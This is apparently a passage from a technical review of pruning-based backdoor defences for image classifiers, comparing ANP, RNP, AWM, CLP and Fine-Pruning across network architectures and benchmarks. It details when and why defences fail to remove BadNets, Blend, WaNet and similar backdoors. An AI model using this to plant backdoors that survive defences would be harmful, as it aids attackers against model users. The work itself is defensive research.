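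MobileNet-V2, which Sandler and colleagues designed in 2018 for phones, replaces each full convolution with three cheaper steps. Leaving out batch normalisation, which follows every step, a block computes

$$u=\mathrm{ReLU6}(Ex),\qquad v_k=\mathrm{ReLU6}(d_k * u_k),\qquad y=Pv$$

ReLU6 is ReLU with its output capped at 6. The matrix $E$ usually expands the input to six times as many channels. The middle step is a depthwise convolution, in which each filter $d_k$ processes only channel $k$. The matrix $P$ then combines these channels into a narrow output, called a bottleneck, with no activation function afterwards. If consecutive bottlenecks have the same shape, a skip connection joins them.

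EfficientNet-B0, which Tan and Le published in 2019, uses the same kind of block, with some 5 × 5 depthwise filters and a smoother activation function called swish. It also has squeeze-and-excitation gates. Before the projection $P$, the gate averages each channel over the image to get a list of numbers $s$ and computes a multiplier between 0 and 1 for every channel:

$$g=\mathrm{sigmoid}\big(B\,\mathrm{swish}(As)\big),\qquad v'_k=g_k v_k$$

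The counts below follow from the standard designs, with ten output classes. They leave out the small layers inside the gates when counting channels.

| Network | Convolutional channels | Narrowest layer | Weights | Weights per channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 5,504 | 64 | 20.0 million | about 3,600 |
| ResNet-18 | 4,800 | 64 | 11.2 million | about 2,300 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 17,056 | 16 | 2.2 million | about 130 |
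| EfficientNet-B0 | 21,008 | 16 | 4.0 million | about 190 |

The two lightweight networks have far fewer weights than the others but three to four times as many channels. Pruning 5% of the channels would therefore remove 240 from ResNet-18 and about 850 from MobileNet-V2.

### ANP and RNP on four architectures

Li and colleagues planted BadNets, Trojan and Blend backdoors in each network, trained on CIFAR-10, and gave both methods 500 clean images. Before repair, the ASR was at least 99.9% in every network. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, and the accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) calculated from their figures.

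| Network | Attack | Clean accuracy before | ANP | RNP | ARR, ANP | ARR, RNP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | BadNets | 93.40% | 91.61% / 0.53% | 92.22% / 0.20% | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| | Trojan | 93.15% | 92.37% / 1.00% | 92.56% / 2.23% | 0.8% | 0.6% |
| | Blend | 93.10% | 92.31% / 0.50% | 92.62% / 0.33% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| VGG-19 | BadNets | 92.63% | 92.37% / 3.31% | 92.57% / 0.38% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
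| | Trojan | 92.67% | 92.44% / 2.60% | 92.31% / 2.49% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| | Blend | 92.60% | 92.17% / 2.93% | 92.06% / 2.72% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | BadNets | 92.89% | 90.48% / 5.92% | 91.67% / 3.17% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| | Trojan | 93.01% | 90.91% / 2.03% | 90.21% / 2.96% | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| | Blend | 92.80% | 86.71% / 1.79% | 90.26% / 1.21% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | BadNets | 76.74% | 34.31% / 3.12% | 65.62% / 2.79% | 55.3% | 14.5% |
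| | Trojan | 76.48% | 28.83% / 3.63% | 68.17% / 1.18% | 62.3% | 10.9% |
| | Blend | 75.52% | 21.43% / 6.32% | 63.77% / 4.38% | 71.6% | 15.6% |

ASR never exceeded 6.32% with either method, so by that measure both worked in every test. For EfficientNet-B0 with BadNets, however, ANP's ARR is (76.74 − 34.31)/76.74, or 55.3%, and RNP's is (76.74 − 65.62)/76.74, or 14.5%. After ANP, the network with the Blend backdoor classified only 21.43% of clean images correctly, about twice the rate of guessing, so its low ASR is weak evidence that ANP found the backdoor.

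The architecture can explain only part of this damage. RNP stopped the BadNets backdoor with a loss of 11 points, so pruning the right channels could remove the backdoor from this network without a larger loss. ANP lost another 31 points because it chose the wrong channels or pruned too many.

RNP's own losses of 8 to 12 points are well above the roughly two points that Li and colleagues normally allow, as were its losses at low poisoning rates. Li and colleagues list EfficientNet as a limitation of RNP when the defender does not fine-tune afterwards.

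Part of ANP's loss may come from its settings. Wu and Wang had halved ANP's disturbance budget to 0.2 for MobileNet-V2. Li and colleagues describe using the suggested 0.4, although they also mention tuning each method. With a budget of 0.4, each normalisation layer can amplify its signal by a factor of up to 1.4. Ignoring biases and caps, the two layers in a ResNet-18 block can amplify it by up to 1.96, and the three in a MobileNet-V2 or EfficientNet block by up to 2.74. A budget of 0.2 reduces the three-layer maximum to 1.73. Lightweight networks might therefore need a smaller budget, but no experiment here isolates the effect.

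### EfficientNet's weak start

EfficientNet-B0 started at about 76% clean accuracy, while the other three networks started at about 93%. It therefore differed from them in both its architecture and how well it had learned its task. The ARR adjusts for starting accuracy, but not for any effect that poor training has on the repair.

Such an effect could work in either direction. A weak network has less accuracy to lose, but it may classify many images correctly by only a small margin, so that deleting a few channels changes its predictions. Its loss on the 500 clean images is presumably high too, which could distort a mask that the defender learns by minimising that loss.

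EfficientNet-B0's weak start may have had more to do with image size and training than with what the network can learn. The original design takes 224 × 224 images and halves their width and height five times. This would shrink a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image to a single position, where a 5 × 5 filter covers one real value and 24 zeros of padding. Many versions for small images halve the size less often. If Li and colleagues kept the original layout, their result may reflect this mismatch more than the design of EfficientNet's blocks. They also describe one training recipe for all their networks, which may have suited EfficientNet less well than the others.

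Xu and colleagues found that on PreActResNet-18, fine-tuning, NAD, FT-SAM and SAU each brought networks to roughly the same final accuracy despite small differences in starting accuracy. This did not hold on VGG-19, which suggests that a formula derived from one network should not be used to correct for low starting accuracy in another.

The twin test used by Xu and colleagues is a better control, though they did not run it on EfficientNet. An experimenter could train an EfficientNet-B0 without the backdoor and apply ANP with the same settings. If this network also lost about 40 points of accuracy, ANP would be unsuitable for the network as trained, with or without a backdoor. A second EfficientNet-B0, trained to about 93% accuracy, would show how much of the loss remains when the network is more accurate before pruning.

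### Lightweight networks with ten clean images

Chai and Chen tested ANP and AWM on two lightweight networks in 2022, MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet V2. Both use depthwise convolutions, but ShuffleNet V2 sends only half the channels through each ordinary block and then shuffles the two halves together. The defender had ten clean images, one per class. Each table cell gives clean accuracy followed by ASR.

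| Network | Attack | No repair | ANP | AWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V2 | Blend | 88.83% / 99.78% | 51.95% / 85.33% | 67.87% / 2.10% |
| | Clean-label | 87.70% / 100% | 57.65% / 22.09% | 66.68% / 9.70% |
| | WaNet | 93.78% / 91.01% | 75.31% / 18.97% | 74.29% / 8.92% |
| | WaNet, all-to-all | 94.08% / 92.72% | 79.28% / 10.33% | 80.97% / 13.38% |
| ShuffleNet V2 | Blend | 84.37% / 99.93% | 44.15% / 32.51% | 69.75% / 2.69% |
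| | Clean-label | 83.41% / 99.78% | 62.47% / 6.53% | 70.33% / 2.19% |
| | WaNet | 89.85% / 99.22% | 64.39% / 4.77% | 76.35% / 7.49% |
| | WaNet, all-to-all | 89.57% / 84.25% | 72.58% / 10.03% | 75.81% / 9.73% |

In Chai and Chen's test against Blend on MobileNet-V2, ANP lowered accuracy by 37 points and still left an ASR of 85.33%. In a later test of the same attack and network by Li and colleagues, ANP reduced the ASR to 1.79% and kept accuracy at 86.71%. Li and colleagues gave ANP 50 times as many clean images and poisoned 10% of the training data, while Chai and Chen poisoned 1% for Blend. The earlier failure is therefore not good evidence that MobileNet-V2 resists pruning.

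ANP did just as badly on ResNet-18 when it had only ten images. Averaged over the attacks in each test, accuracy fell by about 31% of its starting value on ResNet-18, 27% on MobileNet-V2 and 30% on ShuffleNet V2. The ResNet-18 average covers different attacks, so small differences between these figures are not meaningful, but there is no sign that the lightweight networks fared worse.

AWM left a much lower ASR on average, 8.5% on MobileNet-V2 and 5.5% on ShuffleNet V2. Chai and Chen write that AWM consistently removed the backdoors and kept better accuracy than ANP. That holds for most rows, but ANP kept one point more accuracy for WaNet on MobileNet-V2 and left a lower ASR for the all-to-all version. AWM also reduced accuracy on MobileNet-V2 by 13 to 21 points, which is too much for many uses.

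### Whether small networks have less to spare

A network with little spare capacity should lose more accuracy when a defender prunes it. Li and colleagues offer a version of this explanation for EfficientNet-B0, speculating that the "sparse neurons" of lightweight networks hinder unlearning and recovery and make the backdoor channels hard to locate.

The sizes of the four networks do not explain these results well. EfficientNet-B0 has nearly twice as many weights as MobileNet-V2 and about 4,000 more channels, but pruning harmed it far more. If spare capacity depended only on size, MobileNet-V2 should have been harder to prune.

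Chai and Chen provide a better test because they used the same five attacks and the same numbers of clean images on both ResNet-18 and a small VGG. The VGG has six convolutional layers with 32 to 128 channels each, 448 in total. The table gives average clean accuracy and ASR on CIFAR-10, calculated from their results. As in their other CIFAR-10 results, the best realistic ASR is about 10%.

| Method and clean images | ResNet-18 | Small VGG |
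|---|---|---|
| No repair | 88.2% / 99.5% | 86.1% / 99.4% |
| ANP, 5,000 | 85.9% / 17.3% | 68.2% / 13.4% |
| ANP, 500 | 83.5% / 20.3% | 66.9% / 18.0% |
| AWM, 5,000 | 86.9% / 11.4% | 83.0% / 13.2% |
| AWM, 500 | 85.2% / 10.6% | 79.3% / 11.8% |
| I-BAU, 5,000 | 85.8% / 10.6% | 82.2% / 10.7% |

With 500 images, ANP lost less than five points of accuracy on ResNet-18 but 19 points on the small VGG. The two networks' starting accuracies were only two points apart, so a weak start cannot explain the gap. Increasing the number of images to 5,000 barely helped ANP on the small VGG. That network could still be repaired, since AWM and I-BAU both kept its accuracy above 82% with 5,000 images.

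Network size also matters within the VGG family. Li and colleagues lost an average of only 0.3 points with ANP on VGG-19, which has 12 times as many channels as the small VGG. Plain stacks of layers are therefore unlikely to be the problem, although the two groups trained their networks differently.

The ordinary classification task also matters. On German traffic signs, Chai and Chen repaired the same small VGG with ANP and 500 clean images, and average accuracy over the five single-target attacks fell only from 98.2% to 97.6%. The average ASR after repair was 6.4%. Traffic signs are more uniform than the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10, so the network may need fewer of its channels to recognise them. Spare capacity seems to depend on how difficult the task is as well as on the network's size. However, the traffic sign networks were also more accurate before the repair, so pruning may have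 been less likely to change their answers.

Chai and Chen found that ResNet-18 assigned many clean images to the target class when they perturbed it as ANP does, but the small VGG showed no such clear preference. ANP relies on this preference to rank channels, so its poor results on the small VGG could come from a bad ranking as well as from a lack of spare channels.

They also suggest that depth may matter more than the number of weights, because the gap between AWM and ANP narrowed somewhat on the two lightweight networks, which have many layers. The evidence is weak. The lightweight tests used ten images and mostly different attacks, so they are not directly comparable with the table above. The small VGG also may not have more weights than the lightweight networks, since its convolutional layers have only about 290,000, calculated from the listed widths.

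### Broken paths and narrow layers

Chai and Chen's objection to pruning whole channels seems even stronger for depthwise layers. If a defender deletes channel $k$ after the expansion step, filter $d_k$ has no other input, so its output is constant. Deleting the depthwise channel itself breaks the same path. Deleting 5% of the channels in each layer at random would therefore break 1 − 0.95², or 9.8%, of the paths through the two layers.

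After the first block of MobileNet-V2, each projection step combines between 96 and 960 paths, so breaking one should usually do little harm. The bottlenecks look more vulnerable. The first has only 16 channels, and no skip connection runs around its block, so deleting one channel removes a sixteenth of the next block's input. In ResNet-18, every convolutional layer has at least 64 channels.

This reasoning is based on the structure of the blocks rather than on a measurement. It also cannot explain the gap between the two lightweight networks, because MobileNet-V2 has the same kind of paths and an equally narrow first bottleneck. An experimenter could measure the effect by masking the expansion, depthwise and projection layers in separate runs and comparing the results at the same ASR.

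The AWM paper partly tests whether masking whole channels is the problem. On the small VGG, with one nearly invisible trigger, Chai and Chen first replaced ANP's channel mask with a soft mask on every weight, then disturbed the images instead of the weights.

| Clean images | ANP | Soft mask on every weight | The same, disturbing images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 74.80% / 0.44% | 76.35% / 3.17% | 82.08% / 5.81% |
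| 100 | 66.38% / 0.92% | 75.63% / 7.89% | 79.42% / 6.46% |
| 10 | 47.08% / 30.15% | 70.82% / 19.17% | 78.34% / 14.73% |

The finer mask raised accuracy by 24 points with ten images, but by less than two with 500. With 500 images, changing what ANP disturbs added almost six points. At least for this attack, losing whole channels was therefore not the main problem once the defender had a reasonable number of images.

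### Gates

Gates are one of the clearest differences between MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet-B0. When a defender deletes a channel before a gate, its average in $s$ changes, and the gate may alter the multiplier of every other channel in the block. For example, suppose channel A's multiplier is $\mathrm{sigmoid}(2s_B)$ and channel B averages 1, so the multiplier is 0.88. If the defender deletes channel B, $s_B$ becomes 0 and the multiplier drops to 0.50, which shrinks channel A's output by 43% even though the defender didn't prune channel A.

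The same mechanism could cause errors in ANP before any pruning. Disturbing one channel changes the multipliers of the others, so a harmless channel might look sensitive because of the channels it influences.

This fits the results for the two lightweight networks, but it is an inference from two cases. They also differ in activation function, filter size and starting accuracy. However, in tests against BadNets only, Zheng and colleagues found that CLP worked reasonably well on SENet, a ResNet-like network with the same kind of gates. This suggests that gates alone do not always make pruning fail.

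An experimenter could test the idea without training a new network by running each image through the original EfficientNet-B0, recording the gate multipliers, and using them in the pruned copy. If clean accuracy largely recovered, changes in the gates would have caused much of the loss.

### Biases that survive pruning

After ANP prunes a channel, the channel's bias still sends a constant to the next layer, and the size of that constant depends on the activation function. With a bias of −1, the constant is zero after ReLU, about −0.27 after swish, and −1 after a MobileNet-V2 projection, which has no activation function. Lightweight networks therefore pass on more of these constants than ResNet-18 does.

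Keeping the batch normalisation biases of pruned channels probably does more good than harm. Batch normalisation shifts each channel so that its average over the training data equals the bias. Setting the scale to zero and keeping the bias therefore replaces the channel with its average value before activation, which is usually a better substitute than zero.

How a pruning program treats the bias matters most when the pruned channel feeds a depthwise filter. Suppose such a filter's output has a stored mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Setting its only input to zero reduces the output to zero, four standard deviations below the mean. In an ordinary layer where 64 channels contribute equally to the same mean, deleting one shifts the output by about 0.06 standard deviations. This choice should therefore affect MobileNet-V2 and EfficientNet more than ResNet-18 or VGG.

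The surviving biases are therefore unlikely to have caused ANP's collapse on EfficientNet-B0. A direct test would be to prune the same channels with the biases kept and with them removed, then compare clean accuracy.

### Penalties that ignore network size

Dunnett and colleagues object to AWM's sparsity penalty. The losses of ANP and RNP have no such penalty, so this objection cannot explain the results on EfficientNet-B0.

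It may not matter much for AWM either. The total penalty grows with network size, but the optimiser responds to the penalty's slope, which for a single weight is the same in every network. If each weight in a smaller network matters more to clean accuracy, the same penalty will push fewer of its weights to zero. AWM's low ASRs on MobileNet-V2 and ShuffleNet V2 suggest that it still worked despite this.

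Chai and Chen varied the penalty's coefficient from $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-5}$ against a Trojan backdoor with 500 clean images. The results were fairly stable, but large values lowered accuracy. They did not repeat the test across architectures, which is what the objection concerns.

### CLP on depthwise filters

CLP scores a filter by the largest singular value of its matrix, but this score means something different on lightweight networks. The calculations below follow from Zheng and colleagues' definition but are not from their paper.

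A 3 × 3 depthwise filter reads one channel, so its matrix is a single row of nine weights, $w=(w_1,\dots,w_9)$. The product $ww^\top$ is then a single number, and its square root is the only nonzero singular value:

$$\sigma_{\max}(w)=\sqrt{ww^\top}=\sqrt{w_1^2+\dots+w_9^2}=\|w\|_2$$

This is the filter's ordinary length, or norm. After CLP folds in batch normalisation, with scale $\gamma_k$ and stored standard deviation $\sigma_k$, the channel's score is

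$$\frac{|\gamma_k|}{\sigma_k}\,\|w\|_2$$

The matrices of the 1 × 1 filters in the expansion and projection steps have many rows but only one column, so their only singular value is again the norm. Every filter in a MobileNet-V2 block is either depthwise or 1 × 1. Apart from the first layer, CLP therefore prunes the filters of this network whose norms, after normalisation, are unusually large for their layer. The norm alone is a poor guide to which filters carry the backdoor.

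The norm can also be a poor measure of a depthwise filter's sensitivity. For example, a filter with a single central weight of 1 and a filter with nine weights of 1/3 both have a norm of 1, so CLP gives them the same score. But if every pixel of the input rises by 0.1, the first filter's output rises by 0.1 and the second's by 0.3.

A more basic problem is that CLP ignores earlier layers when it compares channels. It can do this in an ordinary network because every channel in a layer receives the same inputs. But each depthwise filter receives a different channel, so its sensitivity also depends on the expansion filter before it. Suppose scores in both layers average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so that CLP with $u=3$ prunes channels that score above 2.2. CLP would keep a path that scores 2 in both layers, for a product of 4, but break one that scores 2.3 and 0.5, for a product of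 1.15.

The narrow layers also limit CLP. With $u=5$, the value that Zheng and colleagues used on Tiny ImageNet, CLP cannot prune any layer with 26 or fewer channels, which includes the 16- and 24-channel bottlenecks of both lightweight networks.

These calculations show that CLP's score is less justified on depthwise networks, but not how often this matters in practice. Dunnett and colleagues found that CLP reduced accuracy much more on EfficientNet-B3, a larger relative of EfficientNet-B0. An experimenter could test whether the score is the cause by scoring each path by the product of its two filters and comparing that ranking with CLP's.

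### Recent tests on other architectures

Two recent papers tested activity-based pruning on quite different networks. *BadPatches* (2025) tested it on a vision mixture-of-experts network, in which a router sends each patch of an image to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Pruning the channels that were least active on clean images did not remove the backdoor on its own. Pruning followed by fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to 3.8% for an attack that ignores the router, but only to 31.4% for one that takes the router into account.

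According to the paper, pruning fails because backdoor features mix with ordinary ones inside the experts. Networks of this type can have 14.7 billion parameters, so having many weights evidently does not guarantee that the backdoor sits in channels that are unnecessary for the ordinary task.

*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested spiking networks, whose units communicate through brief pulses. The attack changes the timing of events in the input and leaves the labels correct. The defender pruned the second-to-last spiking layer, least active units first, until clean accuracy had fallen by four points. On a set of handwritten digits recorded as events, the ASR did not change in either a convolutional or a transformer network. In other tests it fell by up to 28 points, but the largest drops varied so much between training runs that the paper does not consider them reliable.

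The paper's explanation is that a clean-label attack trains the trigger into units that clean inputs already use. The identical result on two architectures fits this explanation because it suggests that the attack mattered more than the network. Neither paper applied ANP, RNP or CLP in these tests or used a network from the four families above.

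## Independent benchmarks and reviews of published evaluations

Most of the comparisons so far come from researchers testing their own method against older ones. A benchmark instead runs many methods under the same conditions. Two large benchmarks from 2024 include pruning, and a 2025 review adds experiments on other kinds of defence.

The 2022 edition of BackdoorBench, which Wu and colleagues maintain, had eight attacks and nine defences. Dunnett and colleagues count only four of those defences as repairs of a trained network. The 2024 edition has 20 attacks and 32 defences, with results for 11,492 attack-defence pairings. Dunnett and colleagues added five methods to BackdoorBench's code and tested 16 repairs in 122,236 experiments, using ten random clean sets for each setting. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge"), reviewed 183 papers on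 backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments.

| | BackdoorBench, 2024 | Dunnett and colleagues | Abad and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | PreActResNet-18, VGG-19, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 | PreActResNet-18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large | ResNet-18, VGG-19, DenseNet-121, ViT-B/16 |
| Image sets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, German traffic signs, Tiny ImageNet | CIFAR-10, German traffic signs, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-1K |
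| Attacks tested | 12 | 8 | 5 |
| Poisoning rates | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | 1%, 5%, 10% | 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 20% |
| Defences tested | 16 of several kinds | 16 repairs | 16 of several kinds |

ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows design features from transformers. In DenseNet, each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers in its block.

None of the 16 defences that Abad and colleagues tested is a pruning method. Their experiments are relevant to pruning mainly because they include NAD and I-BAU, two comparison methods that all three groups tested.

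BackdoorBench also lacks results for about a quarter of its possible pairings. Testing 12 attacks and 16 defences on every network, image set and poisoning rate would give 15,360 pairings, of which 3,868 are missing. ANP, BNP and the entropy method need batch normalisation layers, which ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 do not have. Leaving out these three methods on both networks would account for 1,440 of the missing pairings. For these methods, the benchmark can therefore only compare PreActResNet-18 with VGG-19.

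Dunnett and colleagues did not develop any of the methods they tested. Members of the BackdoorBench team helped develop FT-SAM, SAU, Neural Polarizer, CLP and BNP, so their benchmark is less independent, although its code is public.

### What published tests leave out

Abad and colleagues collected papers from nine leading AI and security conferences between 2018 and 2025. They also included Fine-Pruning and one other defence from elsewhere because many later papers use them as baselines.

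Most of the reviewed papers test on about three image datasets and one to three types of network, usually including a ResNet. Over 73% use MNIST or CIFAR-10, while about 20% use ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. (The review's conclusion gives 73% as the share that use only MNIST or CIFAR-10, a stronger claim.) A defence could therefore depend on some feature of ResNets or small images without these tests revealing it.

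About 65% of the papers at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences report attack success rate (ASR), but only 48% and 39%, respectively, report clean accuracy. Some of these papers are about detecting poisoned images or backdoored networks, where other measures may matter more. But if a paper about repairing a network omits clean accuracy, readers can't rule out that the repair ruined the network.

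Most papers also don't discuss how much their defence harms a network without a backdoor. Xu and colleagues later measured this harm with TARE. Only about 5% of papers report running time, and 58% test their defence against an attacker who knows about it.

Fine-Pruning is the third most common baseline in the 183 papers, and the newest of the top five is from 2021. Beating the usual baselines is therefore little evidence of how a new method compares with other recent ones. If the new methods also beat the old ones in independent tests, that would still be some evidence of progress.

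### Newer methods against the 2018 baselines

Dunnett and colleagues compared the newer methods with Fine-Pruning and plain fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues had both tested in 2018. For each method, they took the median ASR, accuracy reduction ratio (ARR) and recovery difference ratio (RDR) across all settings. No newer pruning method improved on Fine-Pruning's overall performance. ANP, BNP and CLP came close, while RNP and AWM did clearly worse.

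They present the results as box plots and describe them in words. The table below summarises what they found for the pruning methods.

| Method | ASR | Loss of clean accuracy | Where results changed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Low median, but many failures | Low and steady | – |
| BNP | Low median, but many failures | Low and steady | ASR varied by attack and network |
| CLP | Low median, but many failures | Similar median, much more variable | Lost more accuracy on EfficientNet |
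| ANP | Similar to Fine-Pruning, more variable | Similar to Fine-Pruning | Higher ASR on MobileNet and with fewer clean images |
| RNP | High median | Low | – |
| AWM | High median | Low | – |

RNP and AWM also had poor recovery accuracy, as one would expect when the backdoor is still active.

Among the fine-tuning methods, only FT-SAM and SAU had a lower median attack success rate and better recovery than plain fine-tuning, but both lost more clean accuracy. NAD performed about as well as plain fine-tuning, and I-BAU did worse on all three measures. Dunnett and colleagues conclude that progress since 2018 has been smaller than most papers claim.

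Fine-Pruning also fine-tunes the network after pruning it, and Wu and colleagues discuss its results together with those of fine-tuning methods. BNP, CLP, ANP and RNP only prune, so these newer methods may choose channels better than Fine-Pruning does and still fail to beat it. Adding the same fine-tuning to all four would test this.

The benchmark's results also differ from those of the 2023 tests by Li and colleagues, in which ANP and RNP left much lower average ASRs than Fine-Pruning. Li and colleagues adjusted the existing methods for each attack, whereas Dunnett and colleagues fixed the settings in advance.

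### What default settings can hide

A pruning method's results can depend heavily on its settings. Wu and colleagues varied one important setting of each defence on a PreActResNet-18 with a BadNets or Blend backdoor. ASR and clean accuracy changed substantially with the settings of ANP, CLP and the entropy method, but little with I-BAU's.

Dunnett and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default settings for the pruning methods it already included, and settings from the original paper or code for the others. They kept each method's settings the same across all three image datasets. This is realistic, because a defender cannot use attack success rate to tune a method, but settings that work on CIFAR-10 may not suit a task with more classes.

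This may have affected RNP. Its unlearning step should continue until the network's accuracy falls to chance, but Dunnett and colleagues list an unlearning threshold of 0.1 for every image set. If this is the accuracy at which unlearning stops, it is about four times chance for the 43 classes of traffic signs and 20 times chance for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. Stopping too early could leave the backdoor in place, as skipping unlearning does, which would fit RNP's high ASR and small loss of accuracy in the benchmark.

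The benchmark may have set CLP to prune too many channels. It used $u=3$ throughout, but Zheng and colleagues had used higher values for Tiny ImageNet and VGG-16. A lower value prunes more channels, which may be one reason CLP's loss of accuracy varied so much.

ANP may have had an unfair advantage in Dunnett and colleagues' comparison. They ran ANP with BackdoorBench's code, but ran RNP and AWM with each method's original code. Xu and colleagues pointed out that BackdoorBench chooses ANP's threshold by ASR, within a 10% limit on the relative loss of accuracy, and Dunnett and colleagues list the same limit. Unless they changed the selection rule, ANP's threshold depended on triggered images that a defender would not have. This could help explain why ANP consistently beat RNP and AWM, which were both meant to improve on it.

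A method that does badly with default settings may therefore still rank channels well. For example, CLP failed against BadNets with BackdoorBench's defaults but succeeded on a similar network after tuning. The default result is closer to what a defender could expect, but the tuned result better shows whether the right channels were near the top of the ranking. Abad and colleagues also used default settings and acknowledge that they probably underestimated several defences.

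### Which attacks are hardest to remove

Blend was hard to defend against in both benchmarks. Dunnett and colleagues name Blend and SSBA as the hardest of their eight attacks, and Wu and colleagues found that most defences scored poorly against Blend on all four image sets. This is surprising because ANP and RNP almost eliminated Blend in tests by Li and colleagues.

The agreement between the two benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because Dunnett and colleagues planted their backdoors with BackdoorBench's default settings. Some feature of Blend under those settings, such as the strength of the trigger, could make the backdoor hard to remove in both benchmarks.

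Wu and colleagues write that most defences easily remove BadNets, based on tests of a PreActResNet-18 with 5% of the data poisoned. However, Dunnett and colleagues found that the ASR after repair varied widely for every method they discuss in detail except FT-SAM and SAU. Their results combine four networks and include cases where the defender had only two clean images per class, so even a simple backdoor may be hard to remove under worse conditions.

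BNP's results depended especially strongly on the attack. It worked well against BPP but did worse against Blend than any other method that Dunnett and colleagues discuss in detail. Wu and colleagues also found that its results varied by attack and poisoning rate. They suggest that the trigger and the rate change the activation distributions BNP relies on.

Most methods did better against triggers that vary by image than against fixed ones. The way BackdoorBench trains its networks may explain part of this difference. Xu and colleagues found that BackdoorBench leaves training unfinished for WaNet, BPP and Input-aware, which are three of the four varying attacks that Dunnett and colleagues tested. The fourth, SSBA, does not have this problem and was one of the two hardest attacks to remove. The unfinished training affects clean accuracy after repair, but it is unclear whether it also makes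 the backdoor easier to remove.

Dunnett and colleagues also tested whether methods that search for a trigger do better against small patches when they limit the $\ell_1$ norm of the pixel changes (the sum of their absolute values) instead of the $\ell_2$ norm. They saw no clear benefit, but they classified only one of the tested methods, Neural Cleanse, as using $\ell_1$, and they ran it only on CIFAR-10. They classified AWM as using $\ell_2$, although Chai and Chen define its limit with $\ell_1$.

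### Poisoning rates

Wu and colleagues tested five poisoning rates on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18. The ASR after repair with CLP generally rose with the poisoning rate. They suggest that more channels take part in the backdoor at higher rates, which makes them harder to prune without losing accuracy. However, the ASR without a defence also rose with the poisoning rate, so the trend may partly reflect stronger attacks.

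For Fine-Pruning, plain fine-tuning and NAD, the attack success rate after repair first rose with the poisoning rate and then fell sharply. Wu and colleagues explain the fall with an example from the clean-label attack. Before repair, the backdoored network classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly at a poisoning rate of 5%, but only 92% at 10%. Fine-tuning therefore started from a higher loss at 10% and changed the weights more.

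The example may not apply to other attacks. At a poisoning rate of 10%, a clean-label attack puts the trigger on every CIFAR-10 training image of the target class, so fine-tuning has to teach the network to recognise that class without the trigger. An attack that poisons images from all classes does not cause this problem, but Min and colleagues also found that fine-tuning removed several such backdoors at a poisoning rate of 10% and failed to remove them at 1%.

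Dunnett and colleagues found that the poisoning rate had little effect on most methods, and they point out that this conflicts with BackdoorBench. Averaging could explain the conflict, because their results combine eight attacks, four networks and three image sets, so a rising trend in one case can cancel a falling trend in another. They also left out the two lowest rates. Li and colleagues tested rates down to 0.5% and found that ANP and RNP ruined or badly damaged a BadNets network at those two rates.

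Abad and colleagues' CIFAR-100 results for NAD and I-BAU fit the patterns in BackdoorBench fairly well. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), averaged over networks and attacks.

| Poisoning rate | NAD | I-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.3% / 0.6% | 39.6% / 0.6% |
| 0.5% | 65.1% / 32.0% | 39.4% / 24.6% |
| 1% | 64.5% / 33.2% | 40.2% / 24.6% |
| 5% | 61.8% / 20.5% | 38.6% / 25.9% |
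| 20% | 62.1% / 25.0% | 38.2% / 26.2% |

NAD's ASR was highest at 1% and lower at 5%, while I-BAU's hardly changed. The first row also shows that a repair can lower accuracy considerably when there is no backdoor. The four undefended networks averaged 79.9% without an attack, so NAD lowered accuracy by about 12 points and I-BAU by about 40.

### Clean images and harder tasks

Dunnett and colleagues gave the defender 2, 10 or 100 clean images per class. For CIFAR-10, this means 20, 100 or 1,000 images in total, a range that includes the 500 common in earlier tests. Pruning was generally less sensitive than fine-tuning to the size of the clean set. With fewer images, FT-SAM and NAD lost much more clean accuracy, while the losses for BNP and ANP stayed about the same. However, ANP's median ASR rose.

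ANP's steady accuracy seems to contradict Chai and Chen, who found that ANP greatly reduced accuracy when the defender had only ten images. The 10% limit on accuracy loss could explain the difference. If ANP learns a poor mask from a few images and must stop pruning early to stay within the limit, it will leave more of the backdoor in place, resulting in a higher ASR instead of a lower accuracy.

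Both benchmarks found that ANP did worse on harder tasks. In an earlier 2024 version of the BackdoorBench paper, Wu and colleagues reported that ANP worked well on the three easier image sets but much less well on Tiny ImageNet. In the later version, they extended this finding to most defences. Dunnett and colleagues found that ASR after ANP rose with task difficulty.

A lack of clean images probably does not explain this. Dunnett and colleagues gave the defender the same number of images per class for every task, which meant 20 times as many images in total for Tiny ImageNet as for CIFAR-10. At 100 images per class, the defender had 20,000 Tiny ImageNet images, a fifth of the training data.

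### Differences between networks

Before any repair, the same attack can be much stronger on one network than on another. Abad and colleagues measured the following averages on CIFAR-100 without a defence. Each attack cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success rate (ASR).

| Network | No attack | BadNets | Blend | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 76.87% | 68.52% / 97.41% | 66.41% / 51.24% | 67.05% / 47.87% |
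| VGG-19 | 72.44% | 71.80% / 98.04% | 54.42% / 37.02% | 51.65% / 34.15% |
| DenseNet-121 | 79.09% | 70.39% / 99.33% | 69.43% / 49.62% | 68.96% / 45.29% |
| ViT-B/16 | 91.09% | 91.20% / 98.93% | 91.19% / 99.46% | 90.56% / 45.50% |

A Blend ASR of 35% after repair would mean that the defence had done almost nothing on VGG-19 but had stopped about two thirds of the attacks on ViT-B/16. A table that gives only the ASR after repair would show the same result for both.

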